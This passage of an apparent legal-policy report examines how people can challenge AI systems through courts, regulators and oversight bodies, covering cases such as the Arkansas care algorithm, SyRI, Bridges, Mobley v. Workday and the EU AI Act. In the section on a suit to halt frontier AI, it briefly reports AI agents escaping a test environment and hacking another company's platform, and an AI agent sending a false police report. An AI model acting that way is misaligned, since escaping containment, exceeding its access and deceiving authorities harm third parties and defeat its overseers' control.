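Opponents argue that agencies no longer face any consequence for violating NEPA. Bookbinder imagines a two-page impact statement declaring that a new coal plant in a poor neighbourhood will have no significant effects. A judge could order the agency to write more, but the developer could build the plant in the meantime. The bill as introduced also set strict deadlines that developers could enforce in court, and barred the heads of late agencies from travelling more than 25 miles from their offices on official business until they finished. Officials would therefore have had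 much more reason to avoid a late study than a bad one.

The claim that BAAJA destroyed a powerful deterrent is somewhat overstated. Bookbinder himself says that courts had already become far more reluctant to cancel permits, because the agency usually reached the same decision after correcting its study. If cancellations had become rare, ending them helped developers less than BAAJA's supporters suggest and hurt residents less than its opponents suggest. But even a rare penalty can influence officials who do not know whether they will face it, so the worst studies matter more here than the average one.

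Congress could have sped up the cases without going this far. The short time limit and the direct route to an appeals court are both meant to reduce delay, and neither changes the penalty, though lawyers told Law360 in *Permit Bill Speeds Up Project Fights With Appeals Court Push* that skipping the lower court would not guarantee faster results. Judges could then have kept the power to cancel an approval when an agency had ignored a serious risk altogether. For smaller faults, they could have sent the decision back to the agency without cancelling the approval. Lenders would still have faced some uncertainty, since nobody knows in advance which kind of fault a judge will find. But it would have been confined to projects with the weakest studies, whose developers could reduce it by paying for better ones.

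Reformers who want to copy NEPA for AI now have to decide which version to copy. When Reisman and colleagues proposed a court challenge to algorithmic assessments in 2018, a project could lose its permit under the environmental procedure they were adapting. A law modeled on the current American procedure would provide a comment period, a short deadline and a judge who can ask for a better report while the system stays in use.

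Review inside an agency may still be able to delay a project. According to Law360's *Interior Board Stays BLM Data Center Approval In Nevada*, an Interior Department appeals board, which is not a court, suspended approval of the first data centre on federal land because officials had probably violated NEPA by relying on a review written for a solar plant. The remedy clause that Sankar quotes restricts what "the court" may order, so it may not apply to such boards. However, a developer could argue that suspending a permit now breaches section 1401.

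Other environmental laws now matter more in court. Arnold & Porter's lawyers conclude that BAAJA, with some exceptions, does not greatly change the remedies available under the permitting laws themselves, and they expect agencies to keep using NEPA studies to defend permits. A group that can show that a mine will breach the Clean Water Act may therefore still stop it, and a comment that exposed the breach could still be evidence. A family whose only complaint is that 300 lorries a day will pass their house probably has no such law to rely on, and NEPA was often the only legal basis for a claim like theirs.

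## Challenging AI systems in court

People who object to an AI system have never had a law like NEPA to sue under. Their lawyers have instead used older laws, including rules on how agencies make regulations, constitutional rights, data protection, discrimination law and, since November 2026, a California statute on unfair business practices. Depending on the law used, winning has led to the system being scrapped or only to the authority having to adopt it properly.

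### Home care in Arkansas

Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, pays for carers who help severely disabled people wash, dress and eat at home. In Arkansas, nurses decided for about 17 years how many hours of care each person needed, commonly up to 56 a week. According to Midpage, a legal research site, the state's Department of Human Services then took away the nurses' discretion. From 2016, an algorithm assigned each person to a tier with a fixed number of hours. The people who sued said the algorithm cut their hours by 43% on average, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*.

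Their lawyers, from Legal Aid of Arkansas, could challenge how the department had adopted the algorithm without proving that the algorithm itself was bad. Arkansas agencies must publish a proposed rule and let the public comment before adopting it, and the plaintiffs alleged that the department's notice had not disclosed the new method. In 2017 the state supreme court upheld a temporary order against the cuts. It also held that the plaintiffs could go to court without first going through the department's own appeals, so they did not have to contest the cuts one person at a time.

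In May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen ruled that the notice had been inadequate and barred the department from using the algorithm until it adopted the rules properly. The department proposed an emergency rule, and a committee of legislators approved it the same week (Arkansas Online, *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care*, 2018). A contempt order followed, but the state supreme court overturned it. In a dissent reported by Arkansas Online, the chief justice wrote that the department "appears to have circumvented" the judge's ban.

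The department later adopted a new rule with proper notice, and the judge lifted his ban. In April 2019 the supreme court dismissed the department's remaining appeal because there was nothing left to decide, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019).

This is the American AI case most like a NEPA lawsuit, and the victory had the same limit. The department could have brought back the same formula after inviting and reading comments. Instead, it moved to a method that allots standard times to tasks such as bathing. By then the litigation had revealed that the software mishandled cerebral palsy, an error that affected hundreds of people, in most cases by reducing their hours. Commenters in 2015 might have caught the error, but only if the department had told them about the algorithm and how it worked.

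### Secret scores in Houston

From the 2011–12 school year to 2015–16, Houston's school district judged its teachers partly on "value-added" scores, which estimate how much a teacher has improved pupils' test results. The district could dismiss teachers over their evaluations and, according to Courthouse News, aimed to fire 85% of those it rated ineffective. A software company, SAS Institute, calculated the scores and treated its method as a trade secret. Education Week (2017) noted that neither the teachers nor the district could check the scores. The local union sued in 2014 on behalf of nine teachers.

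The teachers who sued relied on the Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, which requires a state to follow a fair procedure, known as due process, before it takes away someone's property. A public teacher's job can count as property if a contract or state law protects it. In the *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith noted that no court in the region had previously ruled on dismissals by private algorithm.

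Smith rejected the argument that the scores were too unreliable for the district to use, since a public employer needs only a rational basis for its policy. But he let the procedural claim go to trial, because a teacher cannot contest a score she has no way to recalculate. The district could not easily correct mistakes either, because the scores depended on one another and changing one could mean recalculating everyone's. He thought the company could keep its method secret, but the district should stop basing dismissals on the scores.

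The district settled that October and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify. AFT, the national teachers' union, reports that the district also paid $237,000 towards legal costs and set up a panel of staff and district representatives to make recommendations on teacher appraisal. The teachers got something close to a formal role in oversight, although the panel could only advise.

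Due process would not have helped many other people scored by algorithms. It binds public bodies, not private companies, and it protects people who could lose something they already have. A teacher with a contract can invoke it, but an applicant the same district rejected generally cannot.

### SyRI and the right to private life

SyRI (System Risk Indication) let Dutch authorities combine data on residents of a chosen neighbourhood, including their work, taxes, benefits, debts and housing. Software then flagged addresses where it found signs of benefit or tax fraud. The government did not publish the indicators or explain how the software weighed them, arguing that fraudsters would adapt. The law did not require anyone to tell residents that the system had analysed their data.

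Several civil liberties and privacy groups, a national council of benefit recipients, and two well-known writers sued the Dutch state over SyRI, and the trade union federation FNV joined them. Dutch law lets associations sue to protect interests that many people share, so the plaintiffs did not need to find a family that SyRI had wrongly flagged. Such a family might not have known that SyRI had prompted an inspector's visit.

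In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The judges accepted that the state may use new technology against fraud but held that it must strike a fair balance with privacy. They could not check whether the legislation struck that balance because the government had kept the model secret. They also saw a risk of discrimination, since the authorities had used SyRI only in "problem" neighbourhoods. The court declared the legislation non-binding, and the government did not appeal.

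This was a much bigger win than the one in Arkansas, because the government could not have made the scheme lawful by adopting it again with better notice. SyRI was also easy to give up, as its projects had not caught a single fraudster, according to a 2019 report in *de Volkskrant*. But Lighthouse Reports later found that officials had continued with a slimmed-down version in poor neighbourhoods, and in 2024 the Dutch parliament passed a law on data sharing between authorities that opponents nicknamed "Super SyRI".

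### Police facial recognition in Wales

Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was in Cardiff before Christmas in 2017 when South Wales Police were scanning the faces of passers-by and comparing them with a watchlist. He encountered the cameras again at a protest the following March. The police did not stop him either time, and the system deleted the data of people who did not match. He sued with the support of the human rights group Liberty. The police did not dispute that he was entitled to bring the case, so he could challenge the system even though it had correctly found no match for him.

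He lost in 2019, but in August 2020 the Court of Appeal of England and Wales found the use of the technology unlawful for three reasons:

- **Private life:** the rules gave individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras.
- **Data protection:** the force's data protection impact assessment (DPIA) did not meet the legal standard.
- **Equality:** the force had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software made more mistakes with women or ethnic minorities.

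The finding on data protection comes closer than any other to a court striking down an environmental impact statement. But the judges found the force's data protection impact assessment (DPIA) inadequate because it had assumed that the scanning did not infringe the right to private life, and so had not dealt with the problem of discretion that the court had just identified in the force's policy. The case is therefore weaker authority for a claimant whose only complaint is that a DPIA left out some relevant evidence.

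The equality finding may have achieved more in practice. The software's supplier had refused to disclose its training data, and the court held that this did not excuse the police from checking the software for bias. South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police then commissioned tests from the National Physical Laboratory. In 2023 the laboratory reported no significant difference in errors between ethnic groups at the setting the police used, although at lower settings the system wrongly matched Black people more often.

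The court declared that the force had acted unlawfully but did not ban the technology. South Wales Police rewrote its policies and was using live facial recognition again by 2022. Other forces have since taken it up, and in 2025 the government paid for ten more camera vans. The case led to some better rules, but Bridges had hoped to end the practice, which is now far more common than when he sued.

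### *Mobley v. Workday*

Private companies do not owe job applicants due process, and the human rights treaty used against SyRI binds governments, not companies. In the United States, the main alternative is discrimination law. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software and every employer turned him down, in some cases within hours (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). In February 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers.

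Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but allowed a claim of "disparate impact", meaning that a seemingly neutral practice screens out a protected group more often. In 2024 she held that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if its software took part in rejecting applicants. In June 2026 she also let claims under California's stricter law continue. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged that Workday runs its tools from its California headquarters, and that it can be liable there for its own conduct wherever an applicant lives.

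If only employers could be liable, and not software vendors, an applicant would have to sue each employer separately and prove the same facts about the same software every time. Workday replies that its customers decide whom to reject. It has also argued that federal age discrimination law lets employees, but not applicants, sue over disparate impact. HR Dive reported that the judge rejected that argument in March 2026, and Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, a running list of developments in the case, records that in July she refused to let Workday appeal the point early.

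In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which people over 40 can choose to join. Workday warned that the group might include hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice," according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). More than 15,000 people have joined, and for many of them the court's notice was probably the first sign that an algorithm might have ranked them.

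Proving the claim is harder. Workday tests its tools for bias and mentions this in a fact sheet, but in May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that the plaintiffs could not see the results. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that she accepted that the company's lawyers had selected the data and that the purpose of the tests was legal advice. She also held that Workday did not have to hand over the employers' data on applicants, because it had no legal right to demand the data from them. Because of the ruling on the tests, the three, whose firm advises employers, recommend that other companies put lawyers in charge of bias testing.

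The latest filings, dated 10 November 2026, show how much the missing data matters. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday asked the judge to refuse the plaintiffs permission to sue on behalf of whole classes of applicants and to break up the age group. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000. A similar argument defeated most of the class in *TransUnion v. Ramirez*. Workday also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained does not record it.

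Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weaker evidence for Workday than it sounds, because a tool can make rejection more likely without making it feel any different, but it does show why individual stories cannot settle the case. Employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024 and made about 27 million offers, or one for every 13 applications, so most applications would have failed whatever the software did.

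The hearing on both requests is due on 9 March 2027, more than four years after Mobley sued. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates, and employers are still using it.

### The suit to halt frontier AI

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing more advanced models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with past harm, such as agents that escaped from OpenAI's test environment in July and hacked another company's platform, and a false report that an AI agent sent to the Philadelphia police. Most of the argument concerns possible future catastrophes. It relies heavily on the companies' own statements, including a warning in Anthropic's share registration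 papers that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

California's Unfair Competition Law lets plaintiffs sue over a business practice that is unfair or breaks another law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful, including letting AI systems improve themselves and releasing systems that hack other people's computers. The plaintiffs also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, meaning conduct that interferes with the health or comfort of a whole community.

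Until 2004, anyone could sue under California's Unfair Competition Law on behalf of the general public. Some lawyers abused this by threatening large numbers of small businesses over trivial breaches and collecting settlements. Voters then approved Proposition 64, which requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property because of the challenged practice. A nonprofit that nobody has overcharged may still be able to sue. In 2023, the California Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue the insurer Aetna because the association had spent staff time responding to a policy that threatened its mission. The mission must be genuine and predate the dispute, and money spent on the lawsuit itself does not count.

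*Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs say they had to divert resources from planned work to deal with the dangers of AI. This claim is stronger for a group that had to drop an existing project than for one founded to campaign about AI safety, which would have spent the money on that subject anyway. A federal court would probably have denied standing to all of them, because in 2024 the U.S. Supreme Court held that groups opposed to an abortion drug could not create an injury by spending money to fight its approval.

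Meta declined to comment, the other defendants did not immediately reply to reporters, and none had filed a response by 13 November. Their lawyers will probably contest standing, then argue that legislators should decide how fast an industry develops. Their best argument may be that California courts can decline to grant orders under this statute that would draw them into complex economic policy. A judge could avoid this problem by ordering something narrower than a halt, such as outside testing before release.

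Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June over ChatGPT's safety and in September asked for an order barring the company from developing new models without outside oversight. That request is still pending. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, and that rules should apply to the whole industry, not just one company. Eight states sued OpenAI in October, seeking to bar it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values.

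State attorneys general generally do not need to show that they lost money, so their cases avoid the nonprofits' first problem. But these cases depend on who holds office, and an attorney general can drop one for political reasons. Another suit against several of the same companies makes the opposite complaint, alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google illegally agreed to slow AI development.

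### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU AI Act does not expressly let anyone ask a court to review a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), or to order one that a deployer has failed to make. People can complain to a market surveillance authority and, in some cases, ask the deployer to explain a decision. A deployer that skips the assessment risks a fine, but the fine provides no remedy to the people affected by the system.

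National courts may partly fill the gap. A woman who loses a benefit could add to an ordinary appeal the argument that the welfare office used the AI system without the required fundamental rights impact assessment. Whether that would make the decision unlawful is uncertain. In a 2023 case about an asylum seeker's electronic file, the CJEU held that a public body's failure to keep certain records required by the GDPR did not by itself make its use of the data unlawful. A deployer would surely cite that ruling and argue that a missing assessment is also a paperwork fault. The woman could reply, with good reason, that an assessment of harm to people's rights protects them far more directly than an internal record does.

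The Act's main addition is Article 110, which puts the Act on the list of laws that approved bodies, typically consumer organisations, can enforce under the EU's 2020 Representative Actions Directive. An approved body can ask a court to stop a company from breaking a listed law if the breach harms, or may harm, consumers' collective interests. It does not need individual consumers' permission or proof that any of them lost money, so it avoids the problem that the plaintiffs suing Workday face. It can also seek compensation, though that is more complicated.

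The directive covers only "traders" who deal with "consumers", which excludes many of the people whom the FRIA is meant to protect.

| Deployer and use | Must make a FRIA from December 2027 | Could a consumer body sue? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bank scoring loan applicants | Yes | Yes |
| Insurer pricing health cover | Yes | Yes |
| Welfare office checking claims | Yes | Probably not, as it is not trading |
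| Supermarket ranking job applicants | No | Probably not, as applicants are not consumers |

The directive could give consumer bodies something close to an environmental group's right to sue when the defendant is a bank or insurer. If a bank adopted a credit model without an FRIA, a consumer body could argue that the omission put borrowers at risk and ask the court to stop the bank from using the model until it had completed an FRIA. No court has decided such a case, because the duty does not yet apply. A consumer body would find it harder to challenge a poor assessment than a missing one, since Article 27 specifies what the assessment must cover but not how well. It would also need to see the assessment, which private deployers do not have to publish.

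The EU's new rules on defective products, which apply from 9 December 2026 and cover software, will not help much either. They compensate people for harms such as injury, damaged property and lost data, none of which a person suffers when a model wrongly refuses them a loan.

### A right to challenge the assessment itself

Most of these plaintiffs had to wait until a system had affected them. The Arkansans had lost hours of care, Houston's teachers had received their scores, and Mobley's applications had been rejected. Under a law modelled on environmental review, people could sue after an authority approved a system but before it scored anyone. If a city council bought software to rank housing applicants and did not test it on disabled tenants as part of its assessment, a tenants' group could challenge the assessment in court while the council could still change the contract.

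Requiring assessments would also give judges an easier question to decide. The plaintiffs in *Workday* must show that the software treats older applicants worse, without access to the company's tests or data on applicants' ages. Plaintiffs challenging an assessment would only have to show that the deployer never checked, or that it ignored evidence someone had sent it. A judge in San Francisco has to consider whether to halt an industry. If the law required developers to assess each new model, she could instead ask whether the assessment of the next one had dealt with the July breakout. Judges have asked that kind of question about dams and pipelines for half a century.

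Legally required assessments could also give applicants evidence for discrimination claims, even if the applicants never challenged the assessments themselves. The magistrate judge in *Workday* kept the bias tests secret partly because the company had not submitted the data to a regulator or used it for business purposes. A company could hardly say the same of an assessment that the law required it to write and file.

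As with a duty to consult, companies could reasonably complain about repeating the same dispute for every buyer and every update. Limiting claims to a product's first use and to substantial changes would address much of that complaint. Objectors also face a risk, because a court that upholds an assessment rules only on the assessment, but the deployer can present the judgment as approval of the system.

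These cases suggest that such a right would work best alongside the older ones, not in place of them. Bridges won largely because of flaws in how the police had prepared and justified their facial recognition scheme, and the police later resumed using the cameras with better documentation. SyRI was a stronger victory because the court held that the law itself violated people's rights, although the authorities still looked for ways around the ruling.

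The remedy would matter as much as the right to sue. Judge Griffen's ruling was worth having because it barred the Arkansas department from using its algorithm until the department had followed the proper procedure. Since 3 December 2026, a federal judge who finds a NEPA review unlawful can only send it back to the agency while the project continues. Under that rule, disabled people in Arkansas would still have had reduced hours while the department rewrote its notice.

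## Complaints to regulators and seats on oversight bodies

A lawsuit requires standing and usually a lawyer. A complaint to a supervisory body often requires neither, and a member of an oversight body can object without waiting for a complaint. The Aarhus Convention has an unusually open complaints procedure. The EU AI Act also lets anyone complain but guarantees complainants very little.

### The Aarhus Compliance Committee

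In 2002 the parties to the Aarhus Convention set up a Compliance Committee to check whether governments were complying with it. Its nine members are legal experts who serve unpaid and in a personal capacity. Any person or group can complain to it for free, without showing that the breach harmed them. Governments can also bring cases but rarely do. Only two of the 98 case summaries in *Case Law of the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee 2004-2025* (Schneider and Andrusevych, 2026) concern cases that a government started.

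A complaint must be about a country or the EU, not a company. The Committee first decides whether to admit it, rejecting complaints that are anonymous, abusive or manifestly unreasonable. It also expects people to have tried their domestic courts, unless those would take too long or offer no real remedy. The government then has up to five months to reply. The Committee normally hears both sides, sends them its draft findings for comment, and adopts a final version, with recommendations if it finds a breach. According to *A cornucopia of Aarhus news* (2026), a blog by barristers at Landmark Chambers, 35% of public complaints have been ruled inadmissible or closed without findings.

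The findings go to the Meeting of the Parties, which member governments hold about every four years. The governments can endorse the findings and choose a response, from advice to a formal caution or the suspension of the country's rights under the treaty. The country reports on its progress, and the Committee tells the next Meeting whether the breach continues.

Pressing a government hard can backfire. In 2021 the Meeting put a decision against Belarus to a vote over Belarus's objections, and Belarus left the treaty the next year (ClientEarth, *2025 Aarhus Meeting of the Parties*, 2025). As a result, people in Belarus lost the right to complain about later breaches.

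### From a complaint in 2008 to a new law in 2021

In 2008 the environmental law group ClientEarth complained that the EU was breaking the treaty's rules on access to justice. The *Plaumann* test kept environmental groups out of the EU courts. Groups could ask EU institutions to review their own decisions, but only decisions of "individual scope", such as a permit for a named company. *Balancing EU Autonomy and International Obligations* reports that about 80% of the requests the Commission received up to December 2020 were wholly or partly inadmissible, more than half of them because they concerned general rules.

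In 2011 the Committee did not find a breach, but it warned that the EU would break the treaty if its courts kept to the same approach and no other procedure made up for it. Neither the courts nor the lawmakers made the necessary changes, and in March 2017 the Committee found that both the EU's review procedure and the CJEU's case law failed to meet the treaty's requirements.

At the Meeting that year, the EU asked the other governments to "take note of" the findings instead of endorsing them, arguing that the Commission could not tell judges how to interpret EU law. Several EU countries reportedly disagreed, but *Environmental democracy under pressure* (Sharman, 2025) explains that the EU negotiates with a single agreed position, which left those countries little room to say so. The Meeting usually decides by consensus, and otherwise needs three quarters of the votes. EU countries made up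 more than half of the treaty's members, so the others could not pass anything against their wishes. The governments postponed the decision until 2021.

The EU used the time to change its law. EU governments asked the Commission for a study in 2018, and in October 2020 the Commission proposed opening the review procedure to general measures. Its proposal left out measures that needed further steps by the EU or national authorities. The Committee criticised this exception, and lawmakers dropped it. The reform also covers measures adopted under other kinds of law, such as farming rules, if they break environmental law. It became law in October 2021, the same month the Meeting finally endorsed the findings.

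After 13 years, ClientEarth got only part of what it wanted. Groups can now ask the Commission to reconsider far more decisions, but the *Plaumann* test still prevents most of them from challenging those decisions directly in court. The complaint still expanded groups' ability to contest decisions, which no lawsuit had done because the EU courts had refused to interpret the treaty as widening access to the courts.

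### The objection that findings do not bind

Even ClientEarth accepted, in *EU is breaching access to justice law, UN committee finds* (2016), that the Committee's findings would not be legally binding. Lawyers disagree about what legal force the findings gain when governments endorse them. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the position to be taken* (2021) treated endorsed findings as an official interpretation that binds every party to the treaty. The legal scholars Barritt and Leino-Sandberg think endorsed findings are not directly binding but help settle what the treaty means, because they record an agreement between governments. The CJEU has avoided deciding the question.

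The EU's behaviour suggests that endorsing findings matters. Its governments held up the decision for four years, until they had a reform to point to. If endorsed findings had no force, the EU's governments could have let the other governments adopt them and done nothing.

Compliance is still patchy. Samvel's *Non-Judicial, Advisory, Yet Impactful?* (2020) tracked compliance with the Committee's rulings on access to justice from 2004 to 2012. Governments had made some progress in fewer than 41% of the cases and none in the other 59%. Samvel concludes that whether governments comply depends mainly on what a ruling asks for and how well that suits domestic conditions, not on whether it is binding. These rulings often require changes to court rules, so they may be harder to follow than one about, say, a late reply to an information request. The study also predates the EU's reform. However, slow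 cases are common. No5 (2026), a barristers' chambers, notes that the UK had still not fixed its rules on legal costs in private nuisance claims, which people complained about in 2013 and the Meeting criticised in 2017 and 2021.

Governments have recently become more willing to resist. In October 2025 the Committee found fault with how the UK had handled its Brexit legislation. Its findings criticised the UK for not routinely consulting the public on draft environmental laws, according to Solicitors Journal's *UK defies Aarhus Convention compliance*. The UK refused to endorse them, and the Meeting postponed the decision that November. When the Committee asked for a plan of action in April 2026, the UK replied that providing one would be inappropriate because the governments had not endorsed the findings. The EU nominated a Commission lawyer for a seat on the Committee but withdrew him after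 the Committee's chair threatened to resign, according to Landmark Chambers' *The Meeting of the Parties*.

Lack of money may be the greater threat. The Council of the European Union's *Eighth session of the Meeting of the Parties to the Aarhus Convention* (2025) records that only about $20,000 was available for the treaty's work in 2026, and that governments chose to keep their contributions voluntary. In *Aarhus Convention*, a campaigner's article, Martins (2026) says that the Committee has a record number of cases and accuses governments of deliberately underfunding it. The UN as a whole is short of cash, so the motive is hard to prove, but the delay is clear. In *Ten years a chair*, Ebbesson (2025) writes that the Committee he led turned out stronger than he had expected in 1998 but has not been able to provide timely reviews. To save time, its present chair has proposed doing less to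 follow up past cases, the part of the procedure Samvel found weakest.

### Complaints under the AI Act

Article 85 of the AI Act lets any person or organisation with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act complain to the market surveillance authority. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* notes that the complainant needs no specific interest in the matter. A tenants' group, a rival company or a retired engineer can therefore complain about a system that has never been used on them. Until the high-risk duties apply in December 2027, however, people can complain about little beyond banned practices and breaches of transparency duties, such as a chatbot that does not tell users it is a machine.

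The authority has few duties to people who complain. The current text of the Act, reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, requires it to take complaints into account in its surveillance work and handle them under its own procedures. The Act sets no deadline and does not oblige the authority to investigate, report its findings or explain why it did nothing.

The GDPR gives a complainant much more. When CK complained about her credit score, the data protection authority had to tell her about the progress and outcome of her case. If an authority does not deal with a complaint, or stays silent for three months, the complainant can take the authority to court. Complainants can also challenge decisions that go against them, and the CJEU held in 2023 that courts must review such decisions fully. Courts cannot always make the authority impose a penalty, because the CJEU held in 2024 that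 authorities have some choice in how to respond. The main gap is that people can complain under the GDPR only about the use of their own data.

Suppose a woman suspects that her welfare office uses a fraud model without the required fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). She can use the GDPR to force an answer about what the office did with her data, but if she reports the missing assessment under the AI Act, she may never hear back. Some countries let people sue an authority for inaction, but usually only if it owed them a decision, and Article 85 does not clearly entitle her to one. According to the European Commission's *Recital 170* page, lawmakers reasoned that EU and national law already gave effective remedies to people whom AI systems harm, but few of those remedies deal with a missing assessment.

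There is a case for the weaker right, to complain without being owed a reply. Market surveillance authorities grew out of product safety, where complaints help inspectors choose what to check, and an authority that must answer everyone has less time for the most dangerous products. Data protection authorities already face this problem. In 2025 the CJEU ruled that Austria's authority could not refuse a man's complaint merely because he had filed 77 in about 20 months. An authority would avoid most of this burden if it owed a reasoned reply, reviewable by a court, only to recognised associations and to people the AI system had helped to judge.

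### Rights bodies and informants

Equality bodies and similar institutions have a stronger position than individual complainants. Article 77 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets national bodies that enforce fundamental rights obtain the documents the Act requires for systems listed in Annex III, if they need them for their work. If the documents do not show whether a system has violated people's rights, these bodies can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test, and the authority must involve them closely.

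Article 77 could help with harms that no individual can detect. An equality body that received 30 complaints about one recruitment tool could read the provider's error rates for each group and ask for a test on realistic applications. In *Workday*, the plaintiffs have spent years in court without getting the company's own bias tests. But Article 77 does not let the equality body order anyone to stop using the tool. To stop its use, the body must persuade the market surveillance authority or use whatever powers national law gives it, which in some countries include going to court. The body will also have few documents to read before December 2027, when most of the duties to write them begin.

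The AI Office will handle investigations of some of the most widely used systems, such as those within the largest platforms. On 12 October 2026 the Commission published draft rules for these proceedings. The rules cover how companies see the evidence against them, how the Commission protects their business secrets, and how long it has to fine them (Rijo 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). The limit is five years, but certain investigative steps restart it, up to a maximum of ten. The Commission took comments until 9 November and plans to adopt the rules by the end of the year.

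A company's right to see the evidence against it can put its critics at risk. The case file may include a message from an employee, or from a shopkeeper who depends on the company's platform for customers and does not want the company to learn her name. Under the Commission's draft implementing regulation, companies see the file only through outside advisers, which reduces this risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) broadly supports the draft but asks for stronger protection of third parties who give the Commission information. The EU's whistleblower law protects employees and contractors from retaliation, but it would not protect the shopkeeper.

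Complainants have more rights under EU competition law. Those with a legitimate interest can comment on the Commission's case against a company. If the Commission intends to reject a complaint, it must give reasons, and the complainant can challenge the rejection in the EU courts. The draft AI rules implement two articles of the AI Act about penalties and companies' rights of defence, so giving complainants a similar role would probably require a change to the Act.

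### Permanent seats

A complaint usually comes after something has gone wrong. Permanent representatives can hear about plans earlier, though their powers vary widely.

| Body | Whom its members represent | What it can do about an AI system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act Advisory Forum | Companies, civil society and researchers | Advise |
| French works council | Employees | Delay a new technology until the employer has consulted it |
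| Dutch works council | Employees | Refuse consent to staff monitoring, unless a judge overrides it |
| German works council | Employees | Block staff monitoring until it agrees or a conciliation committee decides |

The Advisory Forum provides technical expertise and advice to the Commission and to the AI Board, a committee of national governments. The Commission appoints the Forum's members and must balance commercial and non-commercial interests. The EU's fundamental rights and cybersecurity agencies have permanent seats, as do three standards organisations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the members elected two co-chairs for two years at the Forum's second meeting, on 16 November 2026. One co-chair, Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, represents non-commercial views. The other, Catarina Santos Nunes of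 the Portuguese AI company Starkdata, represents commercial views.

The Forum writes opinions when the Commission or the Board asks for them, and neither has to follow them or reply. Its members do get early information. At a November meeting, the AI Office briefed them on enforcement and recent incidents, and they discussed whether to work on AI companions or AI agents. But no seat is reserved for people who claim benefits or apply for jobs, so they must rely on a group the Commission chose. On the day of the meeting, the Commission published its draft FRIA questionnaire. The Commission could ask the Forum whether the form should include a question about consulting affected people, but the Forum cannot delay the form until the Commission replies.

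In Germany, an employer needs the agreement of the works council, which employees elect, before introducing technology that monitors staff behaviour or performance. The courts apply this rule to any system capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends, so it covers much workplace AI, including tools that rank sales staff or measure how fast people answer calls. If the employer and the council cannot agree, either can go to a conciliation committee with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair, whose vote can break a tie. If an employer goes ahead alone, a court can order it to stop.

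A German works council's power over a workplace AI tool depends on whether the employer can use the tool to monitor staff. In January 2024 a works council in Hamburg asked a labour court to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT. The court refused, because employees used their own accounts and the employer could not see what they did there. French employers must consult their works councils about new technology more generally, but the councils have no veto. In February 2025 a court in Nanterre, near Paris, suspended a company's pilot of several AI tools until the company had finished consulting its council.

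Works councils also leave many people out. Fewer than half of Germany's private-sector employees have one, and job applicants do not vote in council elections. A council can protect applicants indirectly, because the employer needs its consent to hiring guidelines, including those drawn up with AI. But its members may care more about how software treats current staff than about which applicants it rejects.

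Claimants, borrowers and tenants affected by a system have no power comparable to that of a works council. Amsterdam's council of benefit recipients could only advise. A works council can usually reach agreement with managers because its members want the company to do well and will meet the same managers again next month. Claimants also have a continuing interest in an office that pays the right people on time, so bargaining could work with them too. A city could fairly object that elected politicians, not a conciliator, should decide how to check public spending. The French model would meet that objection because a claimants' council could delay a system until the city had consulted it properly, but the politicians would still make the decision.

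## Paying for lawyers, experts and time

A welfare office may be required to consult a claimants' council whose members have neither the training nor the time to understand the documents it sends them. A lack of money can also keep people from commenting on an assessment or challenging it in court. Some environmental laws limit how much money people can lose by suing, and others fund lawyers or technical advisers. People affected by AI systems rarely get either kind of help.

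### What a losing claimant pays

In the United States each side normally pays its own lawyers, but in England the loser normally pays the winner's costs too. Article 9(4) of the Aarhus Convention requires that environmental cases not be "prohibitively expensive", and Article 9(5) requires governments to consider ways of helping people with the cost.

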